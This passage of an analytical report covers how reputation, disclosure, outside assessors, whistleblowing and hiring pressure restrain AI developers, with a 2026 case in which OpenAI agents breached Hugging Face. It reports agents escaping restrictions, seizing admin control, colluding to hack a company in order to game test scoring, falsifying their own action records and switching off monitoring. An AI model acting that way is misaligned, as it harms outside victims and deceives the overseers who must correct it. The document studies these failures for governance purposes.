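The Future of Life Institute's index does share the earlier study's main weakness. Its grades rest largely on public policies, research, reporting and company disclosures, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). For information sharing alone, the index gave three companies a B− or better and the other six a D+ or worse. Mistral, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report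 Warns*. The three companies that failed are all among those four. Those three may be careless or merely uncommunicative. Mistral's explanation was that the index does not suit a company that releases its models for anyone to download.

Scorecards work best when a company loosens a published rule, because anyone can compare the two versions. The reviewers noticed that four leading developers had weakened their pledges to pause, but they had no similar way to see what happened inside a company. The index, published on 7 July, ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly for the breadth of its testing. By then, OpenAI's agents had escaped their restrictions more than once during training and testing, and within a week of publication they had broken into another company. The reviewers could not have known about the escapes from the documents they had.

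Testing the models themselves avoids some of this dependence. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that compares how leading models behave as autonomous agents. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, did worst. A developer cannot easily stop outsiders from testing a model it sells or gives away, but it can deny them access to one it has not released. An unreleased model did most of the damage in July.

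### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be cut off from the internet broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems, looking for material that might help them pass their hacking tests. Perrigo (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*, reports that OpenAI's employees did not know about the breach for several days.

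Hugging Face found the intruder with its own monitoring. It reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but that it did not know whose model was behind it. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because it involved real attack code, so it used an open-weight model on its own computers instead. This took some skill, and a hospital or a small charity might never have got that far.

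The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to suspicious activity inside their own systems, and on 20 July they found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had saved. They asked Hugging Face to cancel them, but Hugging Face had already cancelled two because the attacker had taken them. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this as the moment when OpenAI realised the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

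OpenAI deserves some credit for the speed of that last step, but perhaps not much, because Hugging Face might well have identified the culprit without any help. According to OpenAI's own technical report, Hugging Face had already found the name of one of OpenAI's servers during its investigation.

The same report describes what OpenAI's staff had seen earlier. By 26 May, agents in training had reached the internet without permission, and an internal team noticed at about that time. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in the hacking tests, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal software store. OpenAI repaired it, told the software's maker about the flaw and resumed the tests on 7 July. The report adds that leaders responsible for handling incidents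 had not understood the significance of the messages agents were passing to one another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others.

No outside victim reported any of those earlier events at the time, and the public learned of them only in August, after the break-in had made OpenAI explain itself. OpenAI might have published them anyway, but nobody outside the company could have noticed them and forced it to.

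Other disclosures followed, and the time between breach and disclosure varied widely. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes a "wave of admissions" after the Hugging Face news, including one that OpenAI's agents had hacked an Australian government website. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed breaches going back to April.

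| Event | When it happened | When the public learned | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet during training without permission | By 26 May 2026 | 5 August, in a conference talk | About 10 weeks |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | 16 July for the break-in, 21 July for OpenAI's role | 5 days and 10 days from the start |
| OpenAI's agents take non-public data from Australian government websites | June 2026 | After 21 July, and by 16 November at the latest | Between 3 weeks and 5½ months |
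| Anthropic's models break into three organisations during tests | From April 2026 | 30 July | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |

The delay was by far the shortest in the case where the victim noticed the breach and spoke up. The table probably makes disclosure look faster than it is, because it omits breaches that are still secret. Even a delay of three or four months matters, because developers release models so often that they may be selling a different one by the time customers hear about a failure.

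Victims have their own reasons to keep quiet. Announcing a break-in means admitting a weakness. Hugging Face, for example, apologised to its users for an attack that another company's agents had carried out. A victim may also be doing business with the offender, as Hugging Face was.

### What reporters learn from insiders

A reporter can find out about a breach that injured nobody if someone inside the company talks. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* repeats an insider's remark that the company had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. No document on OpenAI's website would have revealed the rushed testing. In a later example, the New York Times obtained company emails about ignored security warnings.

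Companies can make it risky for employees to talk to reporters. Employees who talk may lose their jobs, and some have signed contracts that forbid them to criticise the company even after they leave. The Future of Life Institute says Meta undermines its reasonable-looking whistleblowing policy by enforcing one such agreement. A reporter may also get a one-sided story from a disgruntled source and have no way to check it.

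Without a source, journalists have only the published record, and the record on the White House commitments gave them little material for a scandal. When Transformer checked the commitments a year after the first companies signed them, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told it that most companies were technically meeting most of them, often weakly. For instance, the companies had promised to reward outsiders who reported flaws, but a scheme that left out many of the flaws in their AI models still arguably complied. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, complained that companies said they had tested their models without saying what they had tested for or found.

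### Assessors who hope to be invited back

An external assessor is an outside organisation that a developer allows to test its models or check its safeguards. It can see things that journalists and scorecard-makers cannot, but the developer decides whether to give it access and usually sets the terms.

Two staff members of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) established that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given tasks that faults in the test made impossible, and were looking for a way to trick the scoring system. They apparently broke into Hugging Face mainly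 to find out how the scoring system worked. Hugging Face could not have learned from its own logs why the agents attacked it. Some agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained small falsifications.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, the last of which OpenAI had proposed. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how much damage the agents had done or whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate. The investigators could not question the unreleased model mainly responsible for the attack, which OpenAI had locked away. They had too many records to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack. METR acknowledges that it could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled its investigators.

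OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a description of its scope and terms. The investigators say they stand by their conclusions and that, except where they noted it, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. But they write in a footnote that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They knew that a harsh experience might discourage developers from inviting investigators in future, and they say this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. This disclosure is unusually candid, and other assessors presumably feel the same pressure whether they mention it or not.

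METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation and estimates that it used about $400,000 worth. It also depended on OpenAI for access. OpenAI first offered two days on site and a selection of about 285 records. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, and they ended up with about 1,300 records. If the two sides had quarreled after the first visit, the public report might have been much worse.

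The prospect of future business keeps a merchant honest with his partners, but it gives an assessor a reason to be gentle with the developers it assesses. Suppose an assessor's work is divided equally among five developers. If it publishes a severe report and only the criticised developer stops working with it, it loses a fifth of its future work. If the other four also stop, it loses all of it, and so suffers multilateral punishment for telling the truth. The assessor's reputation with its readers gives it a reason to report candidly, but developers control access to their premises.

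In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors, each with a different job, and linked the agreements to its commitments under the Accord. According to ITPro, the assessors may use some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems.

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models covertly work against their developers, and judge whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them.
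- METR will make two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, focused on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its results.
- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI itself runs late in training.
- Goodfire will analyse models during training to help find faults. It will publish findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

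This arrangement improves on a six-day visit after an accident because assessors who watch a training run can find a breach that harms nobody, which is the kind most likely to stay hidden. But Goodfire's work is partly a service to OpenAI, and a company that helps repair a model has some reason to judge the repair favorably. ITPro gives no details about payment, who may edit a report, or what happens if OpenAI ends an agreement early. Those terms will probably determine how much the public learns.

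The Accord also does not specify who may assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) objects in *Schellman CEO*. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and one of them might hire a firm that had helped design the controls it was checking. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial ties in advance, use defined criteria and submit to outside review. She is right about the gap, though she runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain business from stricter rules on qualifications.

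Better credentials would not fully solve the problem, because even an accredited firm needs the developer to let it in and hire it again. Some people want to take that choice away from developers. METR itself has called for investigations that trace misbehaviour to its causes in training and judge the planned remedies, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* went further. He wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence that Congress gave the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines American plane crashes. He thought legislators should consider imposing this after serious incidents if companies would not agree.

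### Why honesty can cost more than silence

A company that discovers its own breach has to decide whether to report it. Write *C* for what it loses by reporting, *q* for the chance that the breach comes out anyway, and *L* for what it loses in that case. A company that cares only about these losses reports the breach if

*C* < *q* × *L*.

If a company would lose 100 by reporting a breach, and the chance of exposure (*q*) is 0.1, it will keep quiet unless it would lose more than 1,000 by being exposed. People tend to punish a cover-up more than a confession, but in this case they would have to punish it more than ten times as much to make the company report. After the Hugging Face attack, *q* was close to 1 because the victim was already investigating, so even a selfish company would have reported the breach. If staff quietly skip a test, *q* may be close to zero.

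An honest company's reputation can also suffer without anybody lying. Suppose two developers each have 100 incidents a year in which an agent breaks its restrictions. One monitors its agents closely and finds 80, while the other hardly looks and finds 10. If both publish everything they find, the careful developer will seem eight times as dangerous. A customer who wants to punish carelessness may then choose the careless developer, and a developer that foresees this has a reason not to look too hard.

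California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on the company's own disclosures. On 16 November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading the public and creating a public nuisance. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI had told his office it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The suit also cites OpenAI's announcement in October that agents had been able to switch off monitoring, and a research report it published a month later on how hard capable models are to supervise, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI's spokesman complained in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that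 the state was singling the company out for a problem "identified by every major AI lab".

His complaint is only partly fair. Bonta is suing over the conduct and over assurances he says were false, and he also accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency. No court has ruled on any of this. Admitting to an offence doesn't release a company from responsibility for it. OpenAI also may not have volunteered the figure of 80, since Bonta's office had served it with an investigative subpoena in October. Still, what happened to OpenAI may discourage a rival that has privately counted its own incidents from disclosing the number.

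The likely result is later and narrower reporting more than outright lying. A company can define an incident strictly, wait for its lawyers, or invite an assessor to answer seven questions instead of twenty. METR's footnote suggests that assessors may also soften a report to avoid making an example of the company that gave them access. Scorecards, by contrast, reward companies for publishing policies and test results. A developer that wants to look good to everyone therefore has an incentive to publish a lot about its rules but little about its accidents.

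Disclosing a breach does less harm to a developer's reputation once another developer has disclosed one. Anthropic reported its breaches nine days after OpenAI had admitted to the Hugging Face attack. It may have searched its records because of OpenAI's news, but it also had less to fear, since it was no longer the only developer whose models had broken into other companies. If all developers had to report the same kinds of incident on the same date, none would suffer the extra harm of reporting first.

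Customers and recruits could encourage honesty by treating a company more leniently when it reports its own breach. But thousands of customers cannot easily promise that leniency together in advance, the way a regulator can. They would also need to compare the company's record with that of a rival that has reported nothing, and only the rival knows its own full record.

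## Career consequences for individuals

A company's losses do not fall evenly on the people who work there. An executive who releases a model too early may have a new employer by the time customers leave, and an engineer who skips a test may never notice the lost revenue. But people keep their own reputations when they change jobs, so the opinions of future employers and colleagues might restrain them even when the company's interests do not.

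### Working for the next job

The economist Bengt Holmström set out the standard theory of this pressure, known as career concerns, in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, a paper he first circulated in 1982. Suppose nobody knows how talented a manager is, including the manager herself. Employers see only her results, which depend on talent, effort and luck, and they set next year's pay by how talented they think she is. She works hard even if this year's pay is fixed, because good results will make her look talented. Employers expect this effort and allow for it, so she doesn't fool them, but if she relaxed, they would take her weaker results as a sign of less talent.

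Reputational pressure weakens as a career goes on. If talent varies between managers as much as luck varies between years, a manager's first year of results makes up half of what employers believe about her, and her tenth year only an eleventh. One bad episode therefore threatens a recent graduate more than a veteran executive, although the executive makes the important decisions.

Career concerns can support a safety norm only if future employers learn who broke it and see the breach as evidence that the person lacks a quality they want. Neither condition is certain in AI. Hundreds of people contribute to a model's release, and outsiders seldom know who decided to shorten a test. An employer who does find out may not mind, because a manager who drops a test to meet a launch date has shown that she can meet deadlines. A rival developer may value that more than a safety non-profit would.

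Career concerns also affect people who report breaches. A future employer may see a complaint as proof of integrity or as a warning that the person will cause trouble. If most employers take the second view, ambitious people will keep quiet about their colleagues' breaches.

### What scientists lose after a retraction

Science should be a favourable setting for this kind of pressure. Peers decide on a scientist's grants, jobs and promotions, and journals publicly retract papers that turn out to be unsound. In *The career effects of scandal*, Azoulay, Bonatti and Krieger (2017) compared citations to scientists' earlier, unretracted articles after a retraction with citations to the work of scientists who had no retractions. Citations fell by 10% on average. Since the earlier articles had not changed, the fall should reflect a lower opinion of the person who wrote them.

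Eminent scientists lost more than obscure ones when a retraction involved fraud or misconduct, but eminence made no difference when it involved an honest mistake. Peers therefore seem able to tell wrongdoing from error, and a long record of success protects a cheat less than Holmström's model might suggest.

The 10% fall may not be a punishment, however. Azoulay and colleagues think other scientists concluded that the earlier work had been mediocre. A scientist who stops citing unreliable work is protecting her own research, as the Maghribi merchants protected their goods. She has no such reason to avoid the work of a laboratory that skipped a safety test. If a reckless laboratory publishes a training method that works, researchers who refuse to use it only make their own work harder.

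Collaborators seem to be more forgiving than readers. *A Multi-dimensional Investigation of the Effects of Publication Retraction on Scholarly Impact* (2016) found that scientists' influence fell after a retraction, and that the penalty was mostly confined to those mainly responsible. But *The Ripple Effect of Retraction on an Author's Collaboration Network* (Sharma and Mukherjee, 2023) compared scientists who had retractions with co-authors who had none, and found no significant difference in how their collaboration networks changed over the years. *Costly Collaborations* (2014) found that co-authors of retracted papers went on working with about as many people and institutions as before.

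The difference could arise because a scientist can easily cite someone else but may lose years of joint work by dropping a collaborator. But the evidence on collaboration is weaker than it looks, because a retraction may also have harmed the co-authors in Sharma and Mukherjee's comparison group, which would hide part of the penalty. Scientists who stopped publishing altogether could also be hard to spot in a study of who publishes with whom.

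Even this modest penalty depends on a journal's public notice, which identifies the paper and its authors. The notice works like the visible label in Kandori's model. No equivalent notice exists when an AI developer makes a bad decision to release a system.

### Doctors who know and say nothing

Colleagues can penalise a hidden breach only if someone who knows about it speaks up. In *Physicians' Perceptions, Preparedness for Reporting, and Experiences* (2010), DesRoches, Rao and colleagues asked American doctors whether they had done so. In 2009 they sent a questionnaire to a random sample of 500 doctors from each of seven specialties. Of the 2,938 who were eligible, 1,891 (64%) replied.

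Most of these doctors (64%) completely agreed that doctors should report every colleague who is significantly impaired, for example by alcohol or illness, or otherwise incompetent. In the previous three years, 17% had personally known of such a colleague in their own hospital, group or practice. Of those 309 doctors, 67% said they had reported the most recent case to a hospital, professional society or other authority. The other third had not, although many states legally require doctors to report an impaired colleague.

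Of the 309, 19% also said they had at some point failed to report a colleague because they thought someone else was taking care of the problem, 15% because they thought nothing would happen, and 12% because they feared retribution. The first reason may often be sincere, but people engaged in second-order free-riding, who leave enforcement to others, would also explain their silence to themselves this way.

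A reporting rate of two thirds might be good enough if several people know about each case. If three doctors know and decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports is about 96%. But doctors who stay silent because they expect a colleague to report are not deciding independently, and the chance would be far lower if all three made that assumption.

After adjusting for other differences, DesRoches and colleagues found that only 44% of doctors in solo or two-person practices had reported the colleague, against 76% in hospitals and 77% in universities. A doctor in a small practice may depend on the colleague for income or referrals, while a hospital usually has someone whose job is to receive complaints. This complicates the idea that reputation works best in small groups, because people who know one another well share news easily but may also find it hardest to report one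 another.

Graduates of foreign medical schools reported less often than graduates of American ones (45% versus 73%). The survey cannot show why, but people with a less secure position may think they have more to lose. An AI researcher whose visa depends on his employer could reason the same way.

The true reporting rate may be below 67%, because doctors were describing their own conduct and had reason to flatter themselves. But a reviewer for NEJM Clinician pointed out that incompetence is not always clear-cut, so some of the doctors who didn't report may have had honest doubts. The same doubts would arise over AI safety tests.

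### Two breaches in genetics

Geneticists have twice seen a colleague break a widely shared rule about dangerous or premature experiments. Peers condemned both men, but the heaviest penalties came from institutions that could do more than disapprove.

The first case grew out of recombinant DNA research, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten other leading scientists published a letter asking colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments until someone assessed the dangers. Nobody could force scientists to comply, but the moratorium seems to have held. About 140 scientists met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the risk of each experiment.

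This is probably the best example of researchers restraining themselves without law, though circumstances helped. Few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and the pause on most of the experiments lasted only about seven months. The biotechnology industry hardly existed yet, so a scientist who waited gave up little money. Berg and his colleagues also relied on goodwill only until 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, issued guidelines based on the Asilomar recommendations. Institutions that broke them could lose their grants.

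In 1980, Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two young women with beta-thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder, by putting altered genes into their bone marrow cells. He treated them in Israel and Italy, before his university's review committee had approved any such work. After the press reported the experiments, the National Institutes of Health investigated and found that he had broken its rules on human subjects and recombinant DNA. Cline resigned as head of a division and lost federal grants, but he remained a professor.

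Cline's colleagues criticised him severely, but they could not demand an account from him or take away money he needed, as the federal funder did. No court was involved, so the case falls between a reputational sanction and formal enforcement. It does not transfer well to frontier developers, which raise money from investors and customers and do not need government grants to train models.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, caused the second scandal. In November 2018 MIT Technology Review revealed his project to create gene-edited babies, and he then announced that twin girls had been born from embryos he had edited to resist HIV. Most geneticists thought nobody should attempt this yet, because editing can cause unintended changes that a child may pass on.

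Several scientists abroad knew something of He Jiankui's plans. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy by email months before the announcement. He objected and asked to be left out of it, but stayed on as an adviser for the time being. Others privately advised He against the project. None of them went public. They may have doubted that he would go ahead, felt bound by confidentiality, or not known whom to tell. The norm had wide support and respected people in the field knew about the breach, yet the public found out only after the children were born.

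Condemnation of He Jiankui was swift and almost universal. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. Prison had kept him away from embryos, but disapproval alone did not keep him out of science. After his release in 2022, he announced a new laboratory and went back to seeking money and attention for gene editing.

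He also seems to have expected praise, since he had prepared publicity for the births and submitted a paper for publication. Scientists get the greatest rewards for doing something first, so concern for his career may have been part of why he broke the norm. AI researchers may face the same temptation, because colleagues who condemn a reckless experiment may also be fascinated by its result.

### What OpenAI's critics stood to lose

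Until 2024, OpenAI could make it expensive for former employees to criticise the company. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to reveal that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who resigned that spring, said he gave up his equity so that he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

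OpenAI backed down within days, without an order from any court or regulator. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. The company promised not to take back earned equity and released most former employees from the agreement.

Reputational pressure worked quickly here, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. The documents proved what OpenAI had done, and they affected every employee who owned shares, so staff were defending their own savings as well as a principle. A breach that endangers only strangers would not give them the same reason to object.

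Withdrawing the agreement also did not protect people who still worked there. In June 2024, a group of current and former employees published an open letter complaining that whistleblowers lacked protection, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. Two months earlier, OpenAI had fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, over an alleged leak. He replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He believes he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board.

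### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face breach, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation.

Korbak and Balesni were known for defending developers' ability to check for signs of misbehaviour by reading the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer. In a 2025 paper, they had argued that companies should preserve this ability. In the summer of 2026, the researchers raised concerns inside OpenAI about new designs that might make models more capable but harder to understand, according to a Wall Street Journal article that Hindustan Times reprinted as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

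On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model, Astra, used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak inquiry within weeks. Balesni says the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who was then at Redwood Research and had helped METR with its investigation. Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had sent Greenblatt disappearing messages on Signal. A week later OpenAI fired all three in separate, simultaneous meetings. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to The Information.

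The researchers say OpenAI punished them for putting safety first. Korbak wrote that a manager had told him the reason was how he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. In posts reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), he added that "talking to METR was my job" and that he believed the real reason was his months of warnings about monitoring. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Balesni said he was told in his exit call that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI accused Wang of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. All three deny giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

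OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its statement referred to a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described but did not elaborate, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes. A spokeswoman later said that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. She also said that Wang's access to the email was not in itself a problem.

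The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outside commentators believed the researchers. The podcaster Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, thought the stated reasons were weak and was suspicious that each person had received a different one. His suspicion is reasonable, and OpenAI has done little to dispel it. But the company may have good reasons that it cannot lawfully or prudently publish, as Mowshowitz accepts. The design of a frontier model is also a genuine secret. When Anthropic gave METR's staff broad access that October, it too told employees not to share model architectures. And the messages could not establish whether anyone had leaked, because some of them had disappeared.

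Outsiders can't yet tell which account is true, but employees may already be reluctant to talk to assessors. They have seen three colleagues lose their jobs after contact with outside researchers, and they don't know exactly which rule the three are supposed to have broken. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. He has a stake in the dispute, and staff who are afraid are unlikely to confirm this in public. Still, vague rules discourage more conduct than clear ones, because cautious people avoid anything that might be forbidden. The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would help whichever account is true.

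On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to Altman asking what the researchers had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns. They asked for answers by 13 November and a promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*. Members of Congress can embarrass a company with such a letter, but the company does not have to reply.

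The researchers had also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was one of the four assessors with which OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed this but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's September pledge to give assessors the same access as employees. The agreement with Apollo Research, another of the four, bars it from publishing what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something, which gives readers some warning, but an employee's account can still remain unpublished.

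The safety community offered some protection to the people OpenAI distrusted. METR hired Greenblatt after he was named as a suspect in the leak inquiry. Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", soon had a senior post at Anthropic. A critic with scarce skills may therefore lose one job and find another where people admire the criticism. Researchers who are less well known, or who want to stay at the company they criticise, are less protected.

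### Whether anyone has paid for a breach

There is much less evidence that safety breaches damage the careers of those responsible. The strongest apparent example is Altman's removal as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. According to Transformer, the board dismissed him after he allegedly misled its members, mainly about one another. Helen Toner, a director who voted to remove him, later said he had also given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

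But Altman returned within days, after 95% of the staff had signed a letter demanding that he be reinstated and the board resign. In March 2024 he also regained his seat on the board, after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". Toner and Tasha McCauley, another director who had voted to dismiss him, lost their seats. Many employees no doubt supported Altman sincerely, but they were also awaiting a share sale that his departure put at risk. Employees who own part of a company lose money if punishing its leader lowers its value, so they are poorly placed to do it.

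A second possible example is Aleksander Madry, whom OpenAI removed in July 2024 as head of preparedness, the team responsible for catastrophic risks. Less than a week later, Democratic senators wrote to Altman with questions about safety. But according to NBC Los Angeles, OpenAI moved Madry to work on AI reasoning and told CNBC that he would still do core safety work. The report does not describe the move as a penalty for breaching a safety norm.

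The Hugging Face attack should have been a better test, because investigators documented it in detail. According to the House members' letter, when staff warned about monitoring, executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. But Constantin's account of the letter does not name those executives, so a future employer cannot identify them or hold the answer against them. By contrast, the three researchers fired in October are known by name around the world.

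None of these cases clearly shows an executive or researcher losing standing for a safety breach at an AI developer. It may still have happened, since three prominent episodes are a small sample and the most likely penalties are private. A recruiter may pass over a candidate, or a board may choose someone else as the next chief executive. Such penalties may be just, but they deter few other people because few find out about them.

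## Recruiting and retaining staff

An engineer who refuses to work for a careless developer penalises the whole company, including executives who are never publicly named. The refusal can hurt because so few people can do the work. Aaron Sines of the recruitment firm Razoroo estimates that 1,000 people worldwide, or 2,000 at most, can build and deploy a large general-purpose model. He gave the estimate to 이 for a South Korean newspaper report, *저커버그가 직접 뛰었다… 애플·오픈AI 핵심인재 끌어모은 메타*. In 2025, Meta reportedly offered the head of Apple's model-building team more than $200 million over several years.

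These researchers can punish a breach more effectively than almost anyone, because a developer cannot build models without them. An OpenAI investor told Curi (2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*) that chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation to keep their top researchers. Whether the risk of losing researchers restrains a company depends on how many would leave or refuse to join, and on how much their absence would harm it.

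### The price of a bad name

Suppose two developers offer the same job, but one has a record of skipping safety tests. Researchers who dislike that record will want more money to join. Economists call the extra pay a compensating differential. Night shifts often pay more than day shifts for the same reason.

The premium depends on the last person the developer needs to hire. Suppose 600 of 1,500 qualified researchers would want extra pay to join a careless developer and the other 900 wouldn't. If the developer needs 700 people, it can hire them all from the 900 and pay no premium. If it needs 1,000, it has to pay a premium to at least 100 of the 600, and it will probably have to raise other people's pay as well, because colleagues compare salaries.

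Even then, the premium may be small compared with the cost of being careful. For example, a developer might have 1,000 researchers who earn an average of $1 million a year. A full safety test would delay its next model by two months and cost $500 million a month in lost profit, or $1 billion in total. If the developer skips the test, there is a 50% chance that researchers find out and it has to pay them 20% more for three years, which comes to $600 million. The expected cost of skipping the test is therefore $300 million, compared with $1 billion for running it.

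- Cost of running the test: 2 × $500 million = $1,000 million.
- Expected cost of skipping it: 0.5 × 20% × $1,000 million × 3 = $300 million.

The developer skips the test. Higher salaries would make it accept a delay of about 18 days, but salaries would have to rise by two thirds for it to accept a two-month delay.

The result changes if some researchers would leave no matter what they were paid. Suppose exposure would also drive away a few people the company cannot replace, and that losing them would delay a later model by three months. That adds an expected loss of 0.5 × 3 × $500 million, or $750 million, which brings the total to $1,050 million, slightly more than the test would cost. Researchers' leverage over a developer therefore comes mainly from their ability to slow it down by leaving. But the delay from a test is certain and immediate, while the departures may never happen, so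 a developer in a hurry may still take the risk.

### Experiments with ordinary workers

To test whether people accept lower pay from a responsible employer, economists have run experiments that change only what jobseekers hear about the employer. It is hard to tell from pay records alone, because responsible employers may also offer better managers or safer jobs.

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) set up a data-entry firm and varied the wage it offered and whether it presented its work as socially oriented. The social message attracted 25% more applicants, about the same effect as raising pay by 36%. The people it attracted were also more productive and did better work.

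Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, measured how much pay each person would give up, which a larger pool of applicants does not show. Posing as a company, she recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 434 workers in her final sample, 342 saw a short message about the company's gifts to charity and 92 did not. Each worker then stated the lowest wage they would accept, up to 30 cents, for a one-minute job. Burbano offered a randomly chosen wage to those who had said they would take it, so nobody gained by overstating their minimum.

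Workers who had seen the message asked for 14.0 cents on average, and the others asked for 15.8 cents. This 11% difference is weak evidence on its own, because a difference this large would arise by chance 5% to 10% of the time if the message had no effect. Workers with perfect ratings reacted much more strongly. Without the message, they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed about 6 cents of that gap.

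Burbano's second experiment used larger sums. A real start-up advertised two data-entry jobs on Elance, a site for freelancers, and told a random selection of applicants that it wanted to benefit the community and the environment. Those applicants bid $73 on average, 44% less than the $131 that the others bid. But only 79 people took part, and a few very high bids account for much of the gap. When Burbano removed the top and bottom 2% of bids and adjusted for differences between applicants, the gap fell to $33. The message also promised customers excellent service, so social responsibility may not explain the whole gap.

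AI researchers could be more or less responsive than these workers. A researcher may have to give up a million dollars instead of two cents, but someone who already has ten million may hardly miss it. Burbano's result for the best workers is encouraging, since developers compete hardest for the best researchers. She also cites studies in which scientists accepted lower pay for the freedom to do and publish research, and the better-qualified ones gave up more, but that freedom benefited the scientists themselves.

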